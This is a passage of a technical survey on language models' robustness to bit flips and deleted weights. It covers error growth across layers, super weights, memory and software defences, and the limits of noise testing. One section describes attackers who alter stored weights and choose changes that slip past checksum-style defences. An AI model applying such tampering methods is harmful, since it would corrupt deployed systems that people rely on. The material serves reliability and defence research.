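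Sparsity helps because an error in a weight has no effect when its input is zero. Halving the number of active inputs halves the squared error from independent flips and cuts the squared error from aligned flips to a quarter. An activation function with an upper limit also helps because it caps large positive errors, which ReLU passes on in full.

For depth, they assume that each layer multiplies the squared error it receives by λ² and adds an amount ν of its own. After *L* layers, the squared error is

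ν · (1 − λ^(2*L*)) / (1 − λ²)

With 32 layers, this is about 5ν if λ is 0.9 but about 2,100ν if λ is 1.1. Real layers don't all have the same λ, but the formula shows how a small difference per layer can determine whether an error fades or grows until it dominates.

These averages are a poor measure of the error from a typical flip in a floating-point weight. For the weight of 0.02, the largest exponent bit accounts for almost all of the average squared error, although only one flip in 16 affects that bit. Bacellar and colleagues also note that real faults can be correlated, as when a whole line of memory fails. Their formulas would then need extra terms for the shared errors.

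### Random flips in language models

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit at a time in three language models and tested them on 13 tasks. Average accuracy fell by at most about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 on tasks that require longer answers. The average drop can be small even if a few flips are disastrous. If one flip in 16 hit the largest exponent bit, and a quarter of those turned a right answer into a wrong one, accuracy would fall by only about 1.6 percentage points.

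Flips in the results of calculations did little harm in early and middle layers and more in the last three or four, where fewer layers remain to dampen the error. Within the last layer, the down-projection's output was the most fragile. Flips there reduced accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84% to 77% in one model and from 85% to 75% in another. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the down-projection squeezing many numbers into fewer. A simpler explanation is that its output goes directly into the residual stream, and almost no computation follows that could correct it.

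Most known super weights are in early layers, even though these averages make early layers look like the safest place for an error. A layer that tolerates nearly every random fault can therefore still contain the one weight whose loss makes the network fail.

### Deliberate damage and defences

An attacker with access to the stored weights can search for the most harmful changes and combine those whose effects all go in the same direction. The greedy deletions by Sager and colleagues showed a mild form of this in modular addition. Random tests can't estimate the danger because they almost never include the changes an attacker would look for.

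Many servers have memory that corrects single flipped bits, but some chips and parts of chips lack this protection, and some errors are too large for it to correct. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports ten double-bit errors and nine other uncorrectable memory errors in one supercomputer's H100 chips.

Other defences work in software. Lu and colleagues describe earlier methods that store check bits in the least significant bits of each weight, or set a weight to zero when they detect a fault in it. Zero is a sensible replacement for most weights, but setting a super weight to zero causes the collapse. Because super weights are so few, a system could keep several protected copies of each with almost no extra memory. Similarly, when Yu and colleagues compress a model, they round the other weights and restore the super weights at higher precision.

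Huang and colleagues propose adding checksums only to the most fragile layers, using different number formats in different parts of the model, and giving the model more worked examples in its prompt. They also suggest generating the first word of an answer twice and comparing the results. The comparison can catch a temporary calculation error, but a damaged weight would usually produce the same wrong word both times.

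A defence against random errors may not stop an attacker. Lu and colleagues require a layer's weights to satisfy a set of linear equations, which detects random errors because they almost always violate the equations. An attacker who knew the equations could choose changes that still satisfy them. An attacker could also defeat an output code by choosing changes too large for it to tolerate.

A more basic remedy is to train models that don't depend on massive activations. Su and colleagues cite several changes to the attention mechanism that largely remove these activations without making the model worse. Models trained this way should depend less on super weights, though testing this would require deleting weights.

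### What a noise test can certify

A noise test can put an upper bound on how often a model fails under the type of damage it applies. If a model passes with 250 independent sets of random factors, its failure rate under that noise is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to a chip whose weights vary in the same way and by the same amount as in the test. It does not apply to stronger noise, or to correlated errors if the test used independent ones.

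Random tests also don't show how bad the worst case can be, and running more of them barely helps. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so 10,000 random single-bit flips have about a 1 in 11 million chance of including the highest exponent bit of one particular super weight.

The result also depends on which ability the test measures. When Su and colleagues removed the ten experts from DeepSeek-R1, its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, although it could no longer solve the reasoning problems. Subramanian and colleagues found that removing two super weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000 but lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions only from 73% to 61%.

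Before relying on a deployed model, its operators could add targeted tests, such as deleting the weights behind its massive activations and flipping exponent bits in its most fragile layers. Failing such a test proves that the weakness exists, but passing is weaker evidence because the test may have missed the critical weights. Llama-3.2-1B passed when researchers deleted its largest weights, but collapsed when other researchers deleted the weights it depended on.
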